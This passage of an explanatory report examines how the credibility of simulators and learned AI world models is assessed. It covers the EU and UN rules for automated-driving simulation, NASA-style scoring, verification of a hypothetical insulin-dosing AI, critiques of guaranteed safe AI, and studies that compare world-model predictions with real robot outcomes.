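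Part 4 begins with five properties of a credible simulation:

- Capability is what the simulation can do and what risks come with it.
- Accuracy is how well it reproduces the target data.
- Correctness is how sound its data and algorithms are.
- Usability is the training and experience that people need to use it.
- Fitness for purpose is how well it suits this driving system and its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

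Manufacturers demonstrate these properties through five factors. They have to manage the simulation and its versions, show that the team is competent, describe the simulation and its assumptions, and trace the data behind it. The fifth factor combines verification, validation and the characterisation of uncertainty. Under the regulation, the level reached on each factor is compared with the level required, but the levels aren't numbered.

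Under these requirements, a manufacturer whose simulation uses random draws must report how much the results vary and be able to run it again with exactly the same outcome. An equivalent rule for the insulin AI would let an inspector reproduce any one of the 10,000 rollouts. Manufacturers must also search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic, and collect all the evidence in a "simulation handbook".

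The amount of work needed to assess credibility depends on a criticality test that resembles V&V 40's risk grid. The assessor considers how badly people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the driving system, then places each model or tool in one of three classes: those that need the full credibility assessment, those that don't, and those left to the assessor's judgment. A model of tyre grip that determines whether a simulated car stops in time would clearly need the full assessment, while a tool that only draws maps for a report would probably need none.

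To assess uncertainty, the manufacturer estimates how uncertain the model's inputs, parameters and structure are, then runs these uncertainties through the toolchain to see how much they affect the result. If the result is too uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. Suppose a simulated car stops 1.2 metres short of a pedestrian, and its stopping distance is uncertain by 0.9 metres either way. The real car should still stop at least 0.3 metres short. If the uncertainty were 1.5 metres, the car could hit the pedestrian, so the manufacturer might count a simulated run as a pass only if the gap is larger than 1.5 metres. The regulation calls for "proper safety margins" but has no formula for them.

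The assessment ends by defining the envelope in which the manufacturer may use the virtual toolchain as evidence, which is more practical than an overall score. A comparable assessment of the insulin AI might accept its rollouts for correction doses up to 10 units in certain adult patients. Rollouts for 18 units then wouldn't count, however many there were. Setting the limits of the envelope is still partly a matter of judgement, because under the regulation the validation scenarios should be good enough that the toolchain also performs well in scenarios outside them.

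Part 3 of the same annex states that type-approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", so simulation isn't enough even inside the envelope. The approval authority must also conduct or witness physical tests of scenarios such as a pedestrian target crossing the lane at 5 km/h or another vehicle cutting in. It may run further physical tests to check the simulation tool.

The consolidated text of the regulation now dates from 24 March 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect. The amendment added requirements for automated valet parking. In Annex III, it replaced a diagram of distances at junctions and a paragraph on how manufacturers manage safety across their suppliers. It left Part 4 as it was in 2022.

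### UN Regulation No. 185 and its companion

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 was adopted under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

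Under the new rules, manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They must also demonstrate safety through a combination of simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London reports that the draft GTR requires manufacturers to describe a simulation toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any mismatch between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum level of realism, but it requires quality to be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulation software and stands to gain from such rules. A proposed amendment of 10 June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would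 also require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

The simulation evidence goes into a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the two drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests, including virtual ones. Under guidance the European Commission proposed in April, these virtual tests are expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

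In early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is still legally a draft. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do so, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The notice settles a disagreement between reports. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force "in roughly one month", while CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of automotive suppliers, gave late 2026 or early 2027.

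The GTR has no single worldwide compliance date for manufacturers. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the World Forum establishes a GTR by vote, and each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it.

Both rules may soon change. An expert group is scheduled to start a second phase of work in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029. The meeting documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs cover topics including the credibility and testing provisions and "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan warned in an October paper that such systems are hard to inspect and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce. A simulator built as one large neural network has the same drawbacks.

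### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who sets the threshold | Are levels numbered? | Can a strong factor offset a weak one? | Are learned models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 (2018) | The developer, in proportion to model risk | No, they are described in words | There is no formula; each factor has its own target | It was written for models with governing equations |
| FDA device guidance (2023) | The maker proposes it and FDA reviewers may disagree | No | There is no formula; the maker argues that the evidence as a whole is enough | No |
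| NASA-STD-7009 | The NASA programme that uses the model | Yes, 0 to 4 in the 2016 revision | No, engineers report each factor separately | They are not excluded |
| EU 2022/1426, Annex III, Part 4 | The manufacturer, subject to the approval authority | No | There is no provision for it | They are not excluded, but have no rules of their own |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | The manufacturer, within its safety case | No | The safety case is judged as a whole | The rules are technology-neutral; end-to-end AI is under review |

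Developers or manufacturers propose the threshold in every scheme except NASA's, where the programme relying on the model decides. None of the schemes was designed for an AI system that consults its own world model before each action. The EU regulation, for instance, covers the simulations a manufacturer runs to get a vehicle approved, but not the forecasts the car makes while driving.

### Whether the schemes grade the process or the prediction

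Most of these grades describe work that people did, such as testing code, training staff or documenting data. A hospital wants to know how far off a patient's glucose forecast could be in mg/dL, and it can't work that out from a validation score of 3. Two glucose models could receive the same grades for careful work even though one is typically off by 5 mg/dL and the other by 40.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, made a similar complaint about the draft GTR. It called the simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", since they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, but said they lack a clear benchmark for sufficient validation. The alliance has an interest in lighter rules because its members would have to pay for this work. But London, who welcomes the regulation, also finds no accuracy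 threshold in it, and suggests that this is because simulation quality is so hard to measure. London notes that an industry group is trying to develop standard metrics.

There is also no accepted way to calculate how much risk a missing step adds. In *A Perspective on the Integration of Verification and Validation*, Hu, Urbina and Mullins write that skipping code verification lowers a result's credibility and raises the risk, but they know of no formal method for calculating by how much. Sandia National Laboratories, the American nuclear weapons laboratory where they work, grades models on six elements, including the realism of the physics and geometry. The three engineers still list "How good is good enough?" as an open question.

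The main reply is that nobody knows a prediction's error when they need it. Staff can calculate the error of the 18-unit forecast only after giving the injection. Until then, any error figure has to come from other patients and other doses, and whether it applies to this forecast depends on how it was produced. Suppose developers report an average error of 8 mg/dL. If they measured it on the patients whose records trained the model, it is weak evidence of the error for new patients. Even if they used new patients, it is weak evidence of the error at 18 units if all those patients received 4. The grades for test samples, test conditions and relevance are meant to expose such problems.

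Hu and colleagues separate uncertainty from credibility for a related reason. An analysis can produce a precise-looking range for the error and still deserve little trust if the engineers who made it didn't know the conditions well. The hospital therefore needs both the range, such as "8 mg/dL, plus or minus 3", and a grade for the work behind it.

The schemes also take some account of accuracy. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to choose measures of agreement between simulation and reality, justify the tolerance, and show that the simulation meets it. A single tolerance for every use would make little sense, because the acceptable error depends on how close the prediction comes to the danger level.

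The reply doesn't solve the problem that developers usually propose their own tolerance. A weak tolerance with excellent documentation can look impressive, and the alliance doubts that outside assessors always have enough expertise to dispute it. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to fix the tolerance in mg/dL before validation and to report the measured errors next to the grades, separately for each range of doses. Otherwise, a single grade would cover both a forecast for 4 units, where data may be plentiful, and one for 10 units, where there may be hardly any.

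### Where the insulin AI would score lowest

The table below scores the insulin AI's world model on NASA's eight factors for the 18-unit dose. The scores are illustrative and assume competent developers who keep good records.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | The training data are real hospital records of known origin |
| Verification | 2 | Developers can test the code, but nobody specified the rules that the network learned |
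| Validation | 0 | There are no real outcomes for correction doses above 10 units |
| Input pedigree | 2 | Staff measure glucose, but the system has to infer how much earlier insulin is still active |
| Uncertainty characterization | 1 | The rollouts show chance variation, but not what the model fails to know |
| Results robustness | 4 | Rollouts are cheap, so developers can vary every input across its full range |
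| History of use | 1 | The model has little record of use for such doses |
| Management | 4 | Developers keep every version and can repeat every rollout |

Validation would be the weakest factor because 18 units is 80% more than the largest correction dose in the records. In V&V 40's terms, this is a problem with the relevance of the validation activities to the context of use. The same world model might score a 3 for validation at doses up to 10 units if the developers had compared its forecasts with outcomes in new patients.

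Uncertainty characterization would come next, because all 10,000 rollouts came from one world model. The EU regulation calls for manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty in a model's structure as well, for instance by comparing different modelling approaches. The insulin AI's developers could fit several kinds of model to the same records and use each to predict the lowest glucose after 18 units. If the predictions ranged from 35 to 130 mg/dL, the hospital would have good reason to refuse the dose. If the predictions agreed, the developers could claim a higher score for uncertainty, but validation would stay at 0, because the records used to fit the models include no doses above 10 units.

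The 4 for robustness offers limited reassurance because it describes only the model. The developers can thoroughly vary the simulated patient's weight, meals and starting glucose, but this only shows how the model responds at 18 units. They have no evidence that a real patient would respond in the same way. The eight scores average about 2.1, which might be mistaken for moderate credibility. To raise the validation score, the developers would need measurements from patients who had received larger correction doses, perhaps from another hospital's records or a closely supervised study.

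## Verification: checking the model against its specification

Verification is the most mathematical part of assessing an engineered simulator, and it involves no patients or experiments. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides, defines it as assessing how closely a numerical solution matches the exact solution of the mathematical model. Engineers divide it into code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program by running it on problems with known answers, and calculation verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result when the exact answer is unknown.

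### Halving the step

The crude glucose simulator, in which each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL, needs one more equation before it can show how glucose changes over time. Suppose that the body uses up active insulin at a rate proportional to the amount left:

dI/dt = −0.4 I

Here I is the active insulin in units and t is the time in hours. After an 18-unit injection, the exact solution is I(t) = 18e^(−0.4t). Two hours later, 8.09 units are still active, the body has used 9.91, and glucose has fallen from 400 to 251.3 mg/dL.

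Most simulators can only approximate the solution in steps. The simplest way, Euler's method, assumes that the rate at the start of a step holds until the end of it. With one-hour steps, the body uses 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 units in the first hour, which leaves 10.8, and 0.4 × 10.8 = 4.32 units in the second. The simulated glucose is then 400 − 15 × 11.52 = 227.2 mg/dL. This is 24.1 too low, because the program ignores the way insulin runs down during each hour. Shorter steps reduce the error:

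| Step | Simulated glucose after two hours (mg/dL) | Change from the row above | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 227.2 | | 24.1 |
| 30 minutes | 240.6 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| 15 minutes | 246.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

Each halving of the step roughly halves the error, as theory predicts for Euler's method. In code verification, engineers check that the error shrinks at the predicted rate. If a programmer had typed 14 instead of 15, the results would approach 261.2 as the steps got shorter, and the error would settle near 10 instead of shrinking towards zero.

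Without an exact solution, engineers can't fill in the last column, but they can estimate the error from the column before it. If the error is proportional to the step, going from 30 minutes to 15 halves it, so the remaining error is about as large as the change in the result. Here the estimate is 5.6, close to the actual 5.1. Calculation verification would miss the typing mistake, though, because the results would still converge, but to the wrong number.

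Neither check tests whether the right figure for the patient is 15 or 20.

### What engineers can verify in a learned model

A neural world model of glucose might predict the reading five minutes ahead. Developers can't check it by halving the step, because it learned to predict only at five-minute intervals and there is no exact solution for shorter steps to approach. Some networks instead learn a rate of change, which a program uses to calculate glucose in steps. Halving the step works for those, but it only measures how accurately the program follows the learned rule.

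Developers can still verify the software around the network. They can test whether the program that prepared the records kept doses and times in the right order, whether the training code computes the sum it is supposed to maximise, and whether the hospital runs the version of the network they tested. They can also check that the same starting state and random seed always produce the same rollout.

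Rounding can affect the result of a rollout. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and neural networks often use fewer digits than other scientific software to save time. Developers can repeat some rollouts with more digits and see whether the lowest glucose reading changes. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, recompute each collision of a simulated braking system at higher precision before counting it as a failure. Rounding can also undermine a proof. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, warns that conclusions about a network are irrelevant if they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers.

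Nobody can check whether the network learned the intended rule, because nobody wrote that rule down. The nearest thing to a specification is the training objective, which covers only the cases in the records. A network can meet that objective perfectly and still predict anything for 18 units, which the records don't include.

Reviewers can instead test for properties that any correct rule would have, such as obeying conservation laws. A world model of a frictionless pendulum shouldn't create energy, and a simulated patient shouldn't absorb more insulin than staff injected. Reviewers can run these tests only if the model tracks the quantity being tested, and a network that outputs only glucose readings doesn't track total insulin.

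Limiting cases are easier to test, because they need only an extreme input. The glucose of a patient at 400 mg/dL shouldn't drop suddenly without insulin or exercise, but it should fall disastrously after 100 units of insulin. If the insulin AI's rollouts for 100 units also contained no reading below 54, the network would probably have learned a response that levels off somewhere above 10 units, and its clean rollouts for 18 units would not be evidence that the dose is safe. The test would take seconds and put no patient at risk.

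A third kind of test compares a chain of short predictions with a single long one. Developers could train a second network to predict glucose one hour ahead in a single step, then compare its forecast with the one the first network reaches after twelve five-minute steps. If the second network predicts 310 mg/dL and the first predicts 345, at least one must be wrong by 17.5 mg/dL or more, half the difference, because both are forecasts of the same reading.

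These tests can expose a bad model, but passing them all doesn't show that a model is good. A model in which each unit lowers glucose by 15 and one in which each unit lowers it by 20 could both pass, yet lead to different conclusions about whether 18 units is safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's actions are safe, relative to a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ambitious way to do this with three components. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would do, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

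For insulin, the specification might be that glucose stays at or above 54 mg/dL for six hours. The world model could leave the patient's sensitivity open and say only that each unit lowers glucose by somewhere between 12 and 22 mg/dL. The verifier then has to consider the worst case, which for 18 units is

400 − 18 × 22 = 4 mg/dL

The dose fails. Ten units would leave the patient's glucose at 180 or higher, and the verifier could certify at most (400 − 54) / 22 ≈ 15.7 units. This single calculation covers every sensitivity in the range, whereas random rollouts would try only 10,000 of them.

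Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance, because testers may fail to find the serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

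Another argument for proofs is that they have to start from stated assumptions, which regulators and the public can check and challenge. A further argument is that a world model may be much simpler than the AI system whose actions it is used to evaluate, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. People might then be able to understand the model even if they can't understand the AI.

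Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. At level 2, a system learns explicit models of cause and effect, and people can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts fully audit the models, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The insulin AI's world model is at level 1, so its rollouts get little support from an argument designed mainly for models that people can inspect.

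### The gap between the model and the world

The obvious objection is that a proof about a model does not show that the model is accurate. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues for extreme scepticism about claims of strong near-term guarantees. In a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's co-authors, Dickson writes that such proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself" and will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of it. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software was free of certain programming faults, but no proof that the craft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

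Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says the proposal hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit." Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

The main answer is that a model can be vague and still be true. The co-author's reply compares a model that predicts an exact temperature with one that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The vaguer claim is easier to get right, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Formal methods researchers call a model a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything that can happen, even if it also allows for things that can't. The range of 12 to 22 mg/dL per unit is an attempt at one.

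Dalrymple and colleagues also want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model. They give a simple formula. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then an action proved safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

A six-hour glucose forecast in five-minute steps has n = 72. With ε = 0.001, (1 − ε)^n = 0.999^72 ≈ 0.93, so even a dose with a perfect proof could have a 7% chance of causing a dangerous low. The formula makes this gap explicit, but the value of ε has to come from evidence outside the proof.

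They also reply that any AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This does little to address the insulin case, because an AI can kill a patient by an ordinary mistake. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good argument for a model with a stated range of sensitivities, but a poor one for a network whose assumptions nobody can read.

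Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but it can move to a question that is easier to check. Whether each unit lowers this patient's glucose by at most 22 mg/dL is a narrower question than whether 18 units is safe, and a doctor can compare it with the patient's earlier responses. A proof about the insulin AI's learned world model would not leave a narrow question like this, only the question of whether the whole network is accurate for doses that were not in its training data.

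### What researchers have built since

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government-funded programme to put the idea into practice. The programme, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to show AI working in safety-critical physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of course, and the agency later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. The main applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it isn't evidence that modelling the physical world had failed. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann also accepts that as proofs get larger, trust comes to depend on the specifications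 and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

Other researchers have produced proofs that involve a learned world model, for small systems that steer by camera. These systems are hard to verify because no formula describes which image a camera will produce in a given situation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a map from states to images out of explicit geometric transformations. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to map states to images.

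Their network takes the physical state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and draws the image that the camera would show. It is deterministic, so each state has exactly one image. The team trained it on 10,000 pairs of states and images for each task, and penalised it both for wrong pixels and for images that made the controller act differently than it would on the true image. The verification then works with whole sets of states:

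1. It starts from a small cell of starting states, for example all pendulum angles and speeds within a narrow range.
2. It computes a set that contains every image the network could draw for those states.
3. It passes that set through the controller, also a neural network, to get a set containing every possible action.
4. It applies the known equations of motion to get a set containing every possible next state.
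5. It repeats this for 20 steps and checks whether the whole final set lies inside the goal.

So far the result applies only to the world model. To bound the gap between the model and reality, the team ran the system twice from each starting state, once with the true camera images and once with the network's images, and recorded the largest distance between the two paths. They applied conformal prediction, a statistical method, to many such pairs to find a distance that a new pair would stay within at least 95% of the time. They then enlarged the final set by that distance in every direction before checking it against the goal.

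The team tried this on three standard control tasks. The figures give the share of successful starting cells that the verifier managed to certify:

| Task | 95% bound on the gap | Certified in the world model | Certified after adding the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum (swing a pendulum upright) | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

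None of the cells the verifier certified failed in the team's test runs, with or without the bound. But on CartPole the bound made the proof much less useful. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright, or 0.209 radians, and a margin of 0.093 radians leaves 0.116, which is less than 7 degrees. Geng and colleagues describe this loss as a consequence of rigour and explain that small errors grow quickly in CartPole. In a later version of the paper, they claim certificates only for the world model and leave the statistical link to the real system for future work.

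Akinwande and colleagues object that a network with one image per state leaves out the variation that makes camera-based systems hard to verify, such as changes in lighting. Their world model has a few adjustable inputs that stand for physical conditions, and the verifier has to cover every combination within set limits. They tested it on a car that must brake before an obstacle, dividing the range of starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found a collision in 3,498, while 1,825 remained undecided after 550 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor. Random rollouts found most of the collisions with little computing, and nearly all the rest went into trying to prove the other cells safe.

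This is real progress, but the systems are tiny. The colour world model has about 29,000 parameters and produces images of 32 by 32 pixels. Hatfield-Dodds considers a network with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools. The training and test images also came from simulators, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera.

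In both projects the network replaces only the camera, and the car or the pole moves according to equations that engineers wrote down. In the insulin AI, the network also has to take the place of those equations by predicting how the body responds to a dose. Its developers could in principle prove that no starting state within certain limits leads to a predicted reading below 54 mg/dL after 18 units. That would be stronger than 10,000 clean rollouts, because it would rule out a rare bad case that the random draws had missed. But to bound the gap between the model and reality, as Geng and colleagues did, the developers would still need outcomes from real patients who had received such doses.

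## Validation: comparing rollouts with what really happens

Checking code can't settle whether a unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 15 or 20 mg/dL. Developers can find out only by comparing predictions with measurements, and they have to make four choices before they start:

- The quantity of interest is the output that matters for the decision. For the insulin AI, it is the patient's lowest glucose reading in the six hours after an injection.
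- The comparator is the real-world data, for example readings from 500 new patients whose records the developers didn't use in training.
- The metric turns the differences between prediction and reality into a number.
- The acceptance threshold is the worst result that the developers will count as a pass.

A badly chosen metric can hide a dangerous error. Suppose the world model predicts blood glucose 20 mg/dL too high for half the patients and 20 too low for the other half. The average error is zero. The average size of the error is 20, but that treats both kinds of error alike. Predicting too high is more dangerous here, because a patient predicted to stay at 70 may fall to 50. A better metric would be the share of real lows (readings below 54) that the model failed to predict. The false alarm rate is needed too, because a model that predicts a low for everyone never misses one.

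Developers should fix the metric in advance along with the threshold, or they could switch to one on which the model does better.

### Realism, response to actions and correct verdicts

A developer might claim that a world model's rollouts look real, that they respond correctly to actions, or that the model's predictions about success and safety match real outcomes. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a glucose model could produce realistic curves, with a rise after every meal and the right amount of sensor noise, but produce the same curves whether the patient received 2 units of insulin or 10.

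In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) score robot rollouts on both outcome and visual realism, giving outcome more weight. A rollout gets 3 points if it reaches the same outcome as the real robot and looks right, 2 if the outcome is right but objects warp or collide unrealistically, 1 if the video is stable but the outcome is wrong, and 0 if it fails on both. The team took 324,000 short rollout segments from a public competition, chained them into complete episodes of 20 to 30 segments, and had three people score each episode. They concluded that a model's value as an evaluator depends mainly on how faithfully it follows actions over long rollouts, and much less on short-term visual realism.

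Other comparisons had similar results. In *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best scores for visual quality but gained little on measures that matter for robots. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), software agents consulted world models while exploring simulated buildings. When the task was to identify a partly hidden object, an agent succeeded in 50% of 551 episodes without a world model and in 58% with an off-the-shelf video generator of 14 billion parameters. It succeeded in 61% with a generator about a tenth of that size that had been trained further on examples of actions and their results. When the task was to handle objects with a robot arm, the same kind of agent improved only from 44.5% to 46.5% at best. The tests ran in engineered simulators, so they show which properties help an agent but not how well any verdict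 matches reality.

### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger, Schäfer and their colleagues at the Technical University of Munich argue that a learned simulator needs examining before its results can count as evidence, and they propose a way to examine it. Their "admissibility ladder" has five levels, and a world model must pass each level before it can reach the next.

| Level | What developers have to show | Equivalent for the insulin AI |
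|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The rollouts look realistic and stay coherent over time | Predicted curves look like real glucose curves |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | Larger doses lead to lower curves |
| L2, envelope-declared | Within declared conditions and a declared time limit, the responses agree with the real world; the simulator detects and refuses anything outside | Forecasts match measured glucose for doses up to 10 units, and the system refuses to forecast 18 |
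| L3, failure-attributable | When something goes wrong at or beyond the limits, developers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused it | Developers can tell a wrong forecast from a bad choice of dose |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, simulated outcomes correlate with real ones | Doses that do well in rollouts also do well in patients |

Verdicts from a model at L0 or L1 support no safety claim. At L2 they have some validity inside the declared limits, but they count as evidence in a safety argument only at L4. Verdicts from outside the limits are inadmissible at every level.

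The ladder adapts two principles from conventional simulation. First, a simulator needs to be only as faithful as its declared use requires. Oefinger and colleagues reason that if the use is to judge a policy, developers have to establish faithfulness for the actions that policy chooses. Second, developers must declare operating limits. An engineer can design those limits into a conventional system, but a learned model's limits depend on its training data, and developers have to find them statistically.

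The team tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Both generate video of the road ahead and accept a path for the car to follow. The test used 400 driving clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. For each clip, the team commanded a manoeuvre, generated a video, and used a separate network to infer from it what the simulated car had done. On real clips, this network recovered the car's path with an average error of 0.77 metres.

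| Measurement | Vista | Epona | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: distance from real video (Fréchet Video Distance) | 151.3 | 159.4 | Vista |
| L0: the same, with more weight on motion | 51.6 | 86.1 | Vista |
| L0: distance from real driving paths | 2.72 | 2.59 | Epona |
| L1: rollouts that performed the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% | Epona |
| L1: average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m | Epona |
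| L1: rollouts that ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% | Epona |
| L2: time before the average error passed 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | Epona |

A developer who chose by the standard video score would pick Vista, although Epona followed commands better and stayed within the 1.8-metre tolerance (half the width of an American traffic lane) twice as long. Two models are too few to show how often the more realistic model is worse at following commands, but this case shows that a good video score doesn't guarantee that a model follows commands well.

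The experiment measured only a small part of the ladder: L0, L1 and the time limit from L2. The team estimated that limit by comparing the simulated path with the command, not with a real car's path. It did not test whether either model could refuse unfamiliar situations, trace failures to their source or predict real outcomes. The comparison between the models was also slightly uneven, because Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark while the team generated Epona's itself.

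The pass mark for L1 is low as well. A model passes if it performs the right manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, so Vista passed even though two-thirds of its rollouts did not follow the team's command. This is defensible for a level that supports no safety claim. The L4 requirement matters more because it is a correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which can be high even when the world model's estimate of the risk is badly wrong.

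### Learned simulators at driving companies

Driving companies already use such models in their safety work, as Waymo does with its Genie 3 simulator. The British company Wayve subtitled its 2025 report on the driving model GAIA-3 "Scaling world models to power safety and evaluation". The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists policy evaluation among GAIA-3's uses.

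Real-world records to compare with a simulation are hardest to find for the rare and hypothetical events that such simulators are meant to cover. When Waymo's engineers simulate a car continuing where the real car yielded, they have no recording of what would have happened. A company can compare its simulator with recordings of ordinary traffic, or stage a few dangerous situations on a test track, but it then has to argue that a simulator that matches those results is also accurate for rare and hypothetical events.

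A hybrid design leaves less to validate. The survey describes OmniDreams, a learned model that generates only what the car's sensors would record, while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics. Engineers can inspect AlpaSim's rules for how a car brakes, so they are left to test whether the driving system reacts to the generated images as it would to real ones.

### Simulated and real success rates

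Robotics has the most evidence on whether simulated results match real ones, because researchers can run each policy many times in a world model and on a real robot, then compare the success rates. They usually summarise the agreement with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the two rates rise together in an exact straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

In an early study, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) compared a world model's predictions with results from a conventional simulator. They first tested a policy whose own recordings had helped to train the world model. The world model underestimated the policy's success, predicting 69% on one group of tasks where the simulator gave 91%, and 16% on the hardest group, where the simulator gave 47%. The researchers then added increasing amounts of random noise to the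 policy's actions. Success in the simulator fell to 9%, 6% and finally 0%, but the world model predicted 50%, 28% and 12%. Its predictions ranked the three noisy policies correctly but were far too high.

The later version of this work, *WorldGym* by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, compares the world model with real robots and reports that success rates "highly correlate". Papernotes' *WorldGym*, a summary of the paper, gives the figures for three policies on 17 tasks, with 10 trials per task:

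| Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

The predictions are off by 3 to 4 percentage points, which is impressive for a simulator that starts from a single image. The correlation (r) is 0.99 across the three averages in the table, mostly because one policy is much better than the other two, but it is 0.78 across individual tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel in an average over 17 tasks, but they don't cancel for a hospital deciding on one injection.

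Google DeepMind ran one of the largest comparisons with real robots, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. They tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks and ran more than 1,600 real trials. People judged whether each eight-second simulated episode succeeded. The world model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

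The team also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to handle. For the best policy, predicted and real success under these four changes correlated at 0.86, and the model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would be the hardest. Its predicted success rates were again too low. The simulator still reproduced contact between objects poorly, and in one rollout a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another.

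More recent studies report higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares predictions for six policies with 540 real trials and finds r = 0.983. In that test, the world model received a recorded sequence of each policy's actions, so the policy never had to react to the model's mistakes. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports r = 0.989 between 4,188 rollouts of eight policies and a public ranking based on real robots.

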